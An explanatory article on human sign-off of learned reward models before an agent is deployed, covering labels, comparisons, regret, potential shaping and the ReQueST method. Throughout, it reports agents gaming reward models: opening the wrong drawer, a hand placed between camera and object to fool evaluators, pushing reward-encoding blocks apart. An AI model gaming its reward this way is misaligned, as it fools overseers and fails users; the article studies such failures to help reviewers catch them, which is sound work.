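# Human approval of a learned reward model before an agent is deployed

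## What a reward model is and where human approval fits

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Tasks like folding laundry or answering email have no built-in score, so engineers use a reward model, a learned function that scores a situation, an action, a stretch of behaviour or a piece of text. People supply judgments, a neural network learns to predict them, and its predictions are then used as a proxy for what those people want.

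A system that learns from a faulty reward model may pursue whatever the model wrongly rewards. Some methods therefore have a person examine what the reward model has learned and decide whether it is good enough before it is used to train or steer a system. The recorded decision is called an approval, or sign-off.

### A robot that folds T-shirts

In the example of a two-armed household robot that folds T-shirts, the agent is the system that chooses the arm movements to obtain high scores. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, such as reaching for a particular hem when the shirt is crumpled and bringing the sleeve over when it is flat. A trajectory is one attempt, represented as a sequence of camera images, joint positions and movements. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running the policy, either in a real laundry room or in a simulator. The user is the person whose idea of a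 well-folded shirt counts. The reviewer, who may also be the user, examines the reward model and decides whether to approve it.

An engineer can write the score by hand. *ALOE* (2026), a method for improving robot policies after their first round of training, has a hand-written reward for laundry: zero for a neatly folded garment, minus one for each step before that, and a penalty for grasping at nothing, grasping several layers at once, shaking the garment repeatedly, folding before flattening, hitting the table, flattening again halfway through, or running out of time. The penalties seem to come from mistakes robots have already made, but nobody can be sure the list is complete, and the reward doesn't define "neatly".

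A learned reward model is built from examples instead of the list. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators watch videos of shirts being folded and mark the frames where each stage starts and ends. Their model learned from these labels to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Each stage has a fixed share of the scale, equal to the share of the time it takes on average. Labelling progress by elapsed time would have taken less work, but some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so the same flattened shirt could have counted as anything from 20% to 80% done. Chen and colleagues then used the model's scores to decide which demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely. That robot folded a crumpled shirt in 67% of attempts, while one that copied all the demonstrations equally never succeeded.

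### Labels, comparisons and demonstrations

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler kind of label than marked stages. The user marks each moment of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and each category has a fixed reward. A network learns to predict the probability of each category, and the score is the average of the three rewards weighted by those probabilities.

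Comparisons ask less of people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. To turn the answers into a score, the method adds up the predicted reward over each clip, giving totals R_A and R_B, and assumes that

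P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Training then adjusts the network to make these probabilities fit the answers as closely as possible. If clip A's total exceeds clip B's by 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred; a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change it. A reviewer therefore can't interpret a score of 4 without knowing how other behaviour scored.

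With demonstrations, the user does the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the user's actions would be good choices. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that behaviour alone does not determine the function, because a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. People therefore combine demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined them with comparisons and beat plain imitation in seven of nine games.

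Each of these methods produces a function that agrees with the data, but a wrong function can agree with the data too. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that learns from recorded drives in this car may come to reward braking when the light is on, whatever is happening on the road, and still make no mistakes on those drives.

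### Five steps and two places to stop

With a review in it, the work runs in this order:

1. The user gives feedback: labels, comparisons, demonstrations or a mixture.
2. A training algorithm fits the reward model to that feedback.
3. A reviewer examines the reward model.
4. An optimisation algorithm shapes an agent to obtain high scores from it.
5. The operator deploys the agent.

A person can stop the process at step 3, before anything has acted on the score, and again between steps 4 and 5, after watching what the trained agent does. Approval of a reward model is the decision at step 3, where the person judges the objective. If they reject the model, the work returns to step 1 for more feedback.

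People still need to check the agent after they approve its reward model. Even with a correct reward, an agent may explore too little or its training may stall, so that it behaves as though it had some other goal. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. For example, a laundry robot can fold shirts badly even if its reward model correctly judges how well a shirt is folded.

Some designs, though, leave almost no later chance to stop before deployment. The agent in Reddy and colleagues' method has no separate training stage. It plans each action as it goes, using a learned simulator to predict what will follow and the reward model to score the prediction. Unless someone adds a trial run, the reviewer's decision about the reward model is the last one before the agent acts.

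### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the reward model through behaviour the user does not want. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it opened the upper drawer instead. Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Repeating the training with the simulator's record of task completion as the reward raised success by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer openings barely changed. The fault carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after Robometer training and in 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

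The person at either stopping point will miss this hack if they ask only the obvious question. At step 3, that question is whether the reward model can tell success from failure, and Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most of the early failures the robot gets almost nowhere, and those attempts are easy to score low. Robometer scores a success above a wrong-drawer opening only 54% of the time. After step 4, the question is whether the robot has improved at its task, and it has, but it also opens the wrong drawer more often. On average, a success scored 0.64, a wrong-drawer opening 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Optimisation pushes a policy, at least at first, towards whatever scores above its current average, so successes and wrong-drawer openings both became more common.

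Luo and colleagues derive from this a check that fits at step 3. A person runs the starting policy, sorts the attempts (from video, if needed) into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and sees whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made before training. The check works only if somebody has thought of "wrong drawer" as a category and the robot already makes that mistake sometimes. Training also creates new behaviour, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and the starting policy's attempts cannot reveal a trick it has never performed.

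OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an older case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object. The human evaluators mistakenly thought it was grasping the object. OpenAI addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene. Without them, a reviewer looking through the same camera would probably have made the same mistake and approved the reward model.

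### Why judge the objective apart from the agent

Suppose the laundry robot leaves half the shirts in a heap. Michaud and colleagues point out that rollouts like these do not show which step failed. The reward model may score folding incorrectly, or it may be fine and the training of the policy may have gone badly. These problems need different repairs, and the wrong repair can make things worse. More training against a bad reward model, for example, may only make the robot leave shirts in a heap more consistently. Inspecting the reward model directly lets people tell which problem they have.

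Another argument is that if objectives are generally simpler than the behaviour that achieves them, faults should be easier to find in the objective. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference to grow as agents become more capable. They use an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. Leike and colleagues reach a similar view by assuming that judging outcomes is easier than producing them.

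In practice this argument is weaker than it sounds. Even when the goal is as simple as "get to the airport", the network that works out from camera images whether the car has arrived is complicated. RoboReward-8B, one of the reward models in Luo and colleagues' experiments, has about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network), while the policy they trained against it has about 250 million, so the reviewer has to examine the larger network. A strict reviewer may also reject a usable model, since Michaud and colleagues found reward functions that computed the wrong thing and still trained agents that did well.

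Inspecting the reward model before deployment can also prevent harm, and this argument does not depend on simplicity. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the examples of a mobile robot driving into a ditch and an assistant writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. If people can only judge what the agent has actually done, the robot has to drive into the ditch before anyone can mark that as bad. Reddy and colleagues present inspection of the reward model as a safer alternative to deploying the agent and then debugging it. How much this matters depends on the task, since an agent that folds T-shirts badly may only tear a shirt. The argument is also weaker when a good simulator is available, because the agent can crash there repeatedly without doing harm.

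### How the sign-off step appeared

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had no fixed reward model for a person to approve, because theirs kept changing while the agent trained. As the agent practised, people compared clips of its behaviour, and their answers were used to update the reward model. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true objective, and agents drifted into strange behaviour. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same volley over and over. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback should generally continue throughout training.

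In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the actual game fell sharply.

Leike and colleagues turned the approach into a research programme the same year. They separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so that people can trust the reward model and the policy to different degrees, but their own set-up trained both at once. They suggested showing users videos of invented scenarios so that people could object to an outcome before it happened, though they worried that the videos might leave out important details or make no sense to viewers. They also proposed a sign-off, in which the user approves a written plan, rather than the reward model, before the agent carries out the plan.

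Human approval became an explicit step in 2019, in a method where the user labels behaviour generated by a learned simulator. "Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, we deploy," Leike and Reddy wrote. But in the pseudo-code, the loop ends when the model's parameters converge, and only the accompanying prose mentions the user's satisfaction. The experiments also used simulated users, programs that labelled behaviour according to the true reward, so no person had to decide whether the model was good enough.

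People can only sign off on a reward model that is fixed, and the 2017 and 2018 results show that fixed models are risky. Reddy and colleagues addressed this by looking for exploits beforehand. They generated the behaviour that the reward model scores highest and let the user correct it. Interleaved training avoids the problem in a different way, but it lets the agent act while its objective is still changing.

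Researchers have since applied the same basic method to text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI had people compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on their choices, and used it to improve the language model that wrote the summaries. Robotics engineers can now also use general-purpose reward models that someone else has trained. *RoboReward* (2026) offers two for download, along with a benchmark on which no vision-language model did well across all tasks. An engineer who uses such a model gave none of the feedback used to train it, and may first find out what it rewards in step 3.

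## What it means to be satisfied with a reward model

In the method of Reddy and colleagues, the user watches clips of invented behaviour, labels them, and can stop once three conditions hold:

1. The behaviours that the reward model scores highest look right to the user.
2. The behaviours that it scores lowest look bad.
3. The behaviours that it is least sure of are ambiguous to the user too.

Each condition guards against a different error, and a reward model can meet all of them and still be wrong.

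### What the conditions catch and miss

Looking at the highest-scoring behaviour exposes false positives, meaning bad behaviour that the model scores highly. One appeared in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, where a dot has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations started in the lower left corner and ended in the goal, which was up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated from these and also gave high scores for going further in that direction, so its first top-scoring clips showed the dot in the upper right corner, far past the goal. The simulated user labelled these clips neutral, and a few rounds later the top-scoring clips ended inside the goal.

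An agent seeks behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the high scores usually do the most harm. But the agent can only choose among the behaviours available at the time. If a corridor is blocked, a delivery robot takes the highest-scoring detour, which may score well below the top of the scale and which the user may never have seen.

Users can check the lowest-scoring clips for good behaviour, which the agent would learn to avoid if the model scored it that low. In the video game Car Racing, the lowest-scoring clips show the car leaving the road as fast as it can, so that model passes. This check misses bad behaviour that the model scores too highly to appear in those clips. For example, a driving model trained on data without cyclists can give leaving the road the lowest score and still score hitting a cyclist as neutral.

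Reddy and colleagues look for what the model is unsure of by training an ensemble, which is a set of networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings, and finding clips of behaviour on which the networks disagree. If the user can judge such a clip at a glance, the feedback has left a gap. In the navigation task, these clips were concentrated along the edges of the goal and the trap, where a person might hesitate too. However, because the networks all learned from the same labels, they can share a mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

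The user may also find a case ambiguous because they lack the knowledge to judge it. Reddy and colleagues mention that users may be unable to evaluate sequences of drug treatments. Someone with no medical training would find almost any treatment plan ambiguous, so the condition about uncertainty would be met whatever the model had learned.

### Converged or satisfied?

Reddy and colleagues give two stopping rules, convergence in the pseudo-code and the user's satisfaction in the prose, and these can disagree. A model has converged when further feedback hardly changes it, but it can converge on an objective that the user would reject.

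Their example is the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for some people and the driver can divert it onto another track. One possible objective is to harm as few people as possible. Another is never to steer the train into anybody. Suppose that in every training case either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Both objectives then lead to the same action every time. The model converges, but even a thousand more such cases would not show which objective it has learned. That would take a case with several people ahead and one person on the other track.

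Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced the same failure with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons, so careless labelling can't explain the result. The reward model agreed with 97.6% of comparisons in a separate test set. But in almost all the training attempts the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. The ideal distance is zero, but negative distances are smaller, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. It fed the person successfully in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

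More varied data would probably have fixed the problem with the spoon. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a fault that even unlimited data doesn't fix. People who compare short clips often judge them partly by what is likely to happen next. They may prefer a clip that ends with the agent on a ladder because there is a prize at the top, and the usual formula for learning from comparisons then treats being on the ladder as good in itself. The model learns the *value* of a state (how much reward should follow from it) instead of its *reward* (how good it is now).

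Marklund and colleagues' example has three states. The reward is 0 per step in an ordinary state, −1 per step on a stepping stone, and a large amount M at a goal. After the goal the agent returns to the ordinary state, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. By their formulas, if M = 200 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always tries to move on earns an average of 1.95 per step. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of single moves would score the ordinary state 0, the stepping stone 195 and the goal 198, give or take a constant. An agent that pursues those scores stays on the stepping stone forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

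Whether a reviewer would notice the problem depends on the length of the clips. The highest-scoring single moment is the arrival at the goal, which looks right. In a 50-step clip that starts on the stepping stone, the highest-scoring behaviour is to wait there for 49 steps and move to the goal on the last, which looks absurd. Reddy and colleagues used one-step clips in the navigation task and 50-step clips in Car Racing.

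The proof covers only this small example, but Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### Three meanings of "satisfied"

A person who declares themselves satisfied with a reward model could mean that they feel confident in it, that it agreed with them on the test cases, or that an agent pursuing it would lose little of what they want. The last of these is what an approval is for. The usual measure of it is regret, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines as the loss, under one reward function, from using the policy that is best for another:

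regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂)

Here J(π) is the expected total true reward of a policy π, usually with later rewards counting for less. π\* is the best policy under the true reward, and π̂ is the best policy under the reward model. A regret of zero means the agent does as well as it would with the user's real objective.

Language models need a slightly different standard, because their training usually penalises them for moving too far from the initial model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore compares the trained model with one trained with the true reward and a similar penalty.

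Nobody can calculate regret for a task like folding laundry, because doing so requires the true reward, and anyone who had the true reward wouldn't need a reward model. In practice, a reviewer's only evidence about regret is confidence and agreement.

A person's confidence in a reward model is weak evidence of its quality. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine software practitioners graded a language model's answers so that a tool called EvalGen could build automatic checks that matched their grades. The grading screen had a button marked "I'm Tired". Some participants went back for another round, and others stopped because they were satisfied or tired, two reasons that an observer can't tell apart.

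Agreement on test cases is better evidence, but it only covers cases like the ones in the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation moves a language model towards responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and high accuracy on that data doesn't guarantee accuracy on those responses. In another of Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, a reward model for scratching an itch agreed with 92.8% of test comparisons, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the flailing robot higher than the competent one, so the poor result wasn't caused by a failure to optimise the learned reward.

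The choice of test also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models by their accuracy and by how much a language model improved when trained against them. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with improvement, and was a much worse guide than accuracy on the prompts used in training. A reviewer choosing between two of these reward models by benchmark score could easily have picked the worse one.

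### A thousand behaviours

A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to high regret. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 behaviours. The best is worth +10 to the user, and one harmful behaviour is worth −10. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the harmful one +11. Its error on that behaviour is 21, so its mean error over all 1,000 is 0.021. But +11 is the highest score, so the agent picks the harmful behaviour, and regret is 10 − (−10) = 20.

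A model that scores every behaviour 5 points above its true worth has a mean error of 5, which is more than 200 times larger. But it still ranks the behaviours in the correct order, so the agent picks the best one and regret is zero.

| Reward model | Mean error | The agent picks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, except harmful behaviour scored +11 | 0.021 | the harmful behaviour | 20 |
| Every score 5 too high | 5 | the best behaviour | 0 |
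| Exact, except harmful behaviour scored +9 | 0.019 | the best behaviour | 0 |

A test on 100 behaviours drawn at random would miss the harmful one nine times out of ten, but a reviewer who asks for the behaviour the reward model scores highest will see it.

The last row is more awkward because the model has nearly the same fault, but both the regret and the top-scoring behaviour look fine. If something later rules out every behaviour that scores above 9, the agent picks the harmful one. Regret depends on which behaviours are available to the agent, so a reviewer who relies on it needs some idea of the situations the agent will meet.

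*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses two examples to show that the numerical distance between two reward functions does not reliably indicate whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying the true reward by a million produces a function very far from the original, but it ranks every policy in the same order. Two copies of the true reward, one multiplied by one millionth and the other by minus one millionth, are very close together because all their values are near zero, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

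### Potential shaping

Adding 5 to the score of each complete behaviour is harmless. Adding 5 to each *step* may not be, because an agent that can prolong the task then earns more by dawdling. Potential shaping is a more general change that is safe:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The potential Φ gives each state a number, and the discount γ is a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

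Over a whole trajectory, nearly all of these terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that after T steps, the new total is the old total plus γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, and in an endless task with γ below 1, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. For this to hold in a task that ends, Φ has to be zero in every final state. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if Φ is incorrect or changes during training.

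Suppose the laundry robot's true reward is 1 for a finished fold and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Let Φ be 0 for a crumpled shirt, 3 for a flat one and 0 for a folded one, where the task ends. Flattening the shirt now earns 3, and folding it earns 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The total is still 1, but a reviewer who looked at the steps separately would see a model that gives a negative reward for folding, and would probably reject it.

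If the robot flattens and crumples the shirt over and over, it gains 3 and loses 3 each time. The stepping stone in Marklund and colleagues' example has no such offsetting loss. Their faulty model rewards the agent for *being* in a promising state, so the agent can accumulate reward by staying there. If the model had instead added the change in value from one state to the next, as potential shaping does, the best policy would have been unaffected.

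Skalse and colleagues cite a result that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The last of these depends on the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, a bet that pays +10 or −10 on a coin flip is worth the same as no bet if the coin is fair, but not if it is biased. Potential shaping is less sensitive to such changes, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent even when the environment starts to behave differently.

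A learned reward function can be wrong and still train agents that do well. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a grid where an agent should move onto a goal block. The model learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. This works on the training grid because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When they added a second goal block, the outputs went badly wrong, but agents trained on them still did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. They then imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when touched. The agent would go straight to it and never reach a goal. A reviewer who rejected this model for its strange outputs on the second grid would have done so for the wrong reason, since those outputs did the agents little harm. Approving it because the agents did well would have caused a worse problem later if the agent met such an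 object.

### When the user doesn't know yet

All of this assumes that the user has an objective and can recognise departures from it. One objection is that people often work out what they want by looking at cases, so the review partly creates the satisfaction it is supposed to measure.

Shankar and colleagues saw this happen and called it criteria drift. Their participants checked a language model that extracted names from 100 tweets. Two started with the rule that everything extracted must be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output, they wanted only *most* of it to be proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several went back to change earlier grades.

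When people change their criteria after seeing a system's output, they may be learning, or they may be lowering their standards to fit the system. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question but can't settle it. In that study, dietitians and other participants wrote criteria for a language model's advice before and after reading some of it. The average number of criteria each dietitian wrote about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, while the average about visual formatting rose from 0 to 1.4. Some new criteria addressed real mistakes, such as a recommendation of a potentially harmful diet. Others just described features of the answers the dietitians had been shown. The study was small, but the shift away from follow-up questions doesn't seem to reflect anything the dietitians learned about nutrition.

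*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the objection by arguing that if interaction shapes preferences, people's satisfaction can't show whether a system respects what they want or has led them to want what it offers. This risk applies to a reward model under review because its scores help decide which cases the user sees.

If a person's objective takes shape only when they meet a hard case, that is a reason to show them unusual cases during the review, when changing their mind requires only a few new labels. Somebody who has only considered trolley cases with an empty track may have no view about cases where neither track is empty. If the review omits those cases, the rewards assigned to them will depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, not on the person's objective.

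This seems right, but unusual cases are also where people's answers are least reliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having opinions, or changed their answers when the question was reworded. When they removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In their view, someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be reasonable to train on, while someone who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting probably has no preference at all. Wording can also affect answers unintentionally. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which changing only the question could shift people's stated preferences.

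Reviewers can guard against some of this. The staged-evaluation study recommends that experts write down their criteria before they see any output and review outputs afterwards, so that any later change in the criteria is visible. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items in a later session, with different wording and in a different order. If the user's answer to a strange case stays the same, it can go into the training data as a preference. If it changes, the case is ambiguous to the user, and a reward model that scores it with great confidence fails the condition about uncertainty in another way, because it is confident about a case the user is unsure about.

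A change of mind also affects the labels the user gave earlier. If a user relaxes a rule at clip 60, the first 59 labels still follow the old rule, so even a model that has converged well has partly learned an objective the user no longer holds. The user needs to review those labels before anyone approves the model.

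## Showing the user hypothetical behaviour

Unusual cases take a long time to turn up on their own, so Reddy and colleagues use a learned simulator to generate them for the user to label. Their method is ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation. Each query is a clip that an algorithm builds from scratch, choosing its contents so that the user's labels will improve the reward model.

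### From recordings to invented clips

ReQueST starts with recordings of the environment, which need no labels. Reddy and colleagues mostly made theirs by letting an agent act at random, though they suggest safe demonstrations or records of past failures would also work. A network learns from the recordings how episodes usually begin and what each action usually leads to. This gives every trajectory τ a probability p(τ), which is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the state and action before it. If the states are images, another network first compresses each one into a short list of numbers (32 in Car Racing).

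The rest is a loop:

1. The algorithm makes four clips: one on which the ensemble disagrees most, one with the highest predicted reward, one with the lowest, and one as different as possible from everything labelled so far.
2. The user labels each step of each clip good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Every network in the ensemble trains again on all the labels.
4. The user either goes round again or stops.

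Ideally, the algorithm would pick the clip whose labels would most improve the eventual agent. That would require averaging over all possible trajectories and knowing where the agent will be deployed, so Reddy and colleagues use substitutes that are easier to compute. The algorithm includes the lowest-reward clip because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary data, and the networks learn to recognise them better with more examples.

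A clip only gives evidence about the reward model that existed when the algorithm made the clip. Suppose the highest-scoring clip shows a robot blocking a doorway. The user labels this unsafe, and the algorithm retrains the networks. The new model probably scores doorway-blocking lower, but the user hasn't seen what it now scores highest. To approve a model on this evidence, the user has to look at new clips made with that model, find nothing to correct, and stop without retraining. The published loop has no such step, because each round ends with retraining.

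### Measuring disagreement

The score for disagreement over a clip is

J_u(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ_t (1/m) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

Here |τ| is the number of steps in the clip and m is the number of networks, which was four in all experiments. At each step t, p_i is the set of probabilities that network i assigns to the three labels, and p̄ is the average of these sets over all networks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

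Suppose two networks are certain that a step is good and the other two are certain that it is unsafe. The average is then 50% good and 50% unsafe. Each network's divergence from that average is ln 2, so the step scores about 0.69. If all four networks instead give 50% to good and 50% to unsafe, the predicted reward is the same, but the step scores zero because every network matches the average.

Ignoring the second case makes sense for training, because the networks may already have learned that labels for such steps are mixed. It makes less sense for a reviewer, because all four networks could be equally uncertain about a step that the user would find easy to judge, and the search for disagreement would miss it.

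### Realistic or informative

Left to maximise one of these scores freely, the algorithm may produce clips that make no sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is whichever of the four scores the clip is for. The second term is lower for less likely trajectories, and λ sets how much that matters.

Two driving clips with made-up numbers illustrate the effect of λ. In clip A, the car cuts a corner across the grass, with J = 5 and log p = −2. In clip B, the car appears in the middle of a lake, with J = 9 and log p = −40. Clip B scores higher when λ is 0.05 (7 to 4.9), but clip A scores higher when λ is 0.2 (4.6 to 1).

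Reddy and colleagues tried a range of values, from zero up to a setting that they write as λ = ∞. In that setting, the algorithm chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the simulator fills in everything that follows. The best value depended on the task:

| Task | Best λ | What the queries looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classification | intermediate | ambiguous but coherent digits |
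| 2D navigation | 0 | a dot placed anywhere on the map |
| Car Racing | ∞ | drives that the simulator could produce |

The navigation result comes from how the task was built. Each query was a single step from a fixed corner, in which the dot could travel at most a hundredth of the width of the map, so a realistic query could never have shown the trap in the opposite corner. Reddy and colleagues describe this as a sanity check, in which λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail.

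In Car Racing, which is closer to what a person would face, optimised clips were incomprehensible even when λ was high. To make them understandable, Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real recorded state and restrict each following state to a blend of outcomes the simulator had predicted. Even with these restrictions, the clip optimised for novelty with λ = 0 took the car to the white void at the edge of the map.

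The best λ for training isn't necessarily the best for a review. A highly realistic clip can fail to show a fault that appears only in situations the simulator rates as improbable, and an agent searching for reward may well steer towards those situations. An unrealistic clip can show the fault but leave the reviewer unsure whether any agent could reach that situation. It would make sense to look at the highest-scoring clips at several values of λ. If the top realistic clip looks fine but the top unrealistic one looks absurd, the reviewer at least knows that the approval depends on the agent staying in familiar situations.

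### Three experiments with simulated users

The experiments compared ReQueST with two baselines in which the user could give feedback only on states the agent reached by acting in the training environment. In one baseline, the agent tried to maximise reward under the current reward model, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. In the other, it acted at random.

In the digit task, each query is a picture and the label is the digit it shows, so the task involves no behaviour. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test contained only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the baseline because it could generate digits that the training environment lacked. However, the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits, so the generator's training data already included 0 to 4.

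In the navigation task, the dot started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, next to the trap, during the test. ReQueST's reward model classified 100% of unsafe states as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models classified none of them as unsafe, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%. That figure seems to count only agents caught in the trap, since none of the baseline agents completed the task. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, the baselines' failure isn't surprising, because an agent that starts in the lower left rarely gets near the trap.

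Car Racing used the same starting conditions in training and testing, and ReQueST still beat both baselines. The baselines' clips were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road, so their reward models were poor at distinguishing good, neutral and unsafe driving.

When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models in the *training* environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. In these tests, invented cases were an advantage only when the agent was going to meet something new. Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with a baseline that drew clips from the simulator at random, without aiming for disagreement or high reward. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline in the first two tasks and did significantly better in Car Racing, so the benefit came partly from how the clips were chosen and not just from having a simulator.

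Reddy and colleagues also removed each type of clip in turn. In navigation, removing the clips that maximised disagreement made the reward model less accurate, but removing any one of the other types, including the clips the model scored highest, did no harm. In Car Racing, removing the lowest-reward clips did the most harm. The highest-scoring clips are still the ones in which a reviewer can see reward hacking before an agent does it, and an experiment that measures only accuracy doesn't capture that benefit.

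Because the users were simulated, the experiments didn't measure user satisfaction, and they also make strange queries look easier to answer than they are. A person might be confused by a dot that had jumped across the map, but the program that labelled the navigation clips only had to check whether the dot was inside the goal, inside the trap or outside both.

### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the programs with paid contractors. Their agent sees a small arena in first person and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch two red blocks that are part of its reward system. The distance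 between the blocks encodes the reward, so the agent can get a high reward by pushing them apart, without eating anything.

To build the simulator, 20 contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid the dangers. Their 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 trajectories. Teaching the reward model took another 10 person-hours. In the first round, a contractor judged 500 clips of random movement. In the second, a contractor judged 200 clips that the algorithm had optimised for either the highest or the lowest predicted reward. The researchers optimised no clips for disagreement or novelty, so this evidence bore on only the first two of the three conditions for being satisfied with a reward model.

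The contractors gave their judgments as reward sketches, which are curves drawn with a mouse underneath the video to show how well the agent is doing at every moment. Under the instructions, the curve should be at 0 when no apple is in view, 2.5 when an apple is far off, 5 when it is close and 10 when it is very close. Near the edge or a block, the curve should drop straight to −10. Sketching a 50-frame clip took about 90 seconds, although the clip covers less than a second of play.

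A sketch gives the reward model a number for every frame, which made a large difference. When Rahtz and colleagues used the labels good, neutral and unsafe instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of success. With sketches, it could also learn from all the clips in which the agent only got closer to an apple.

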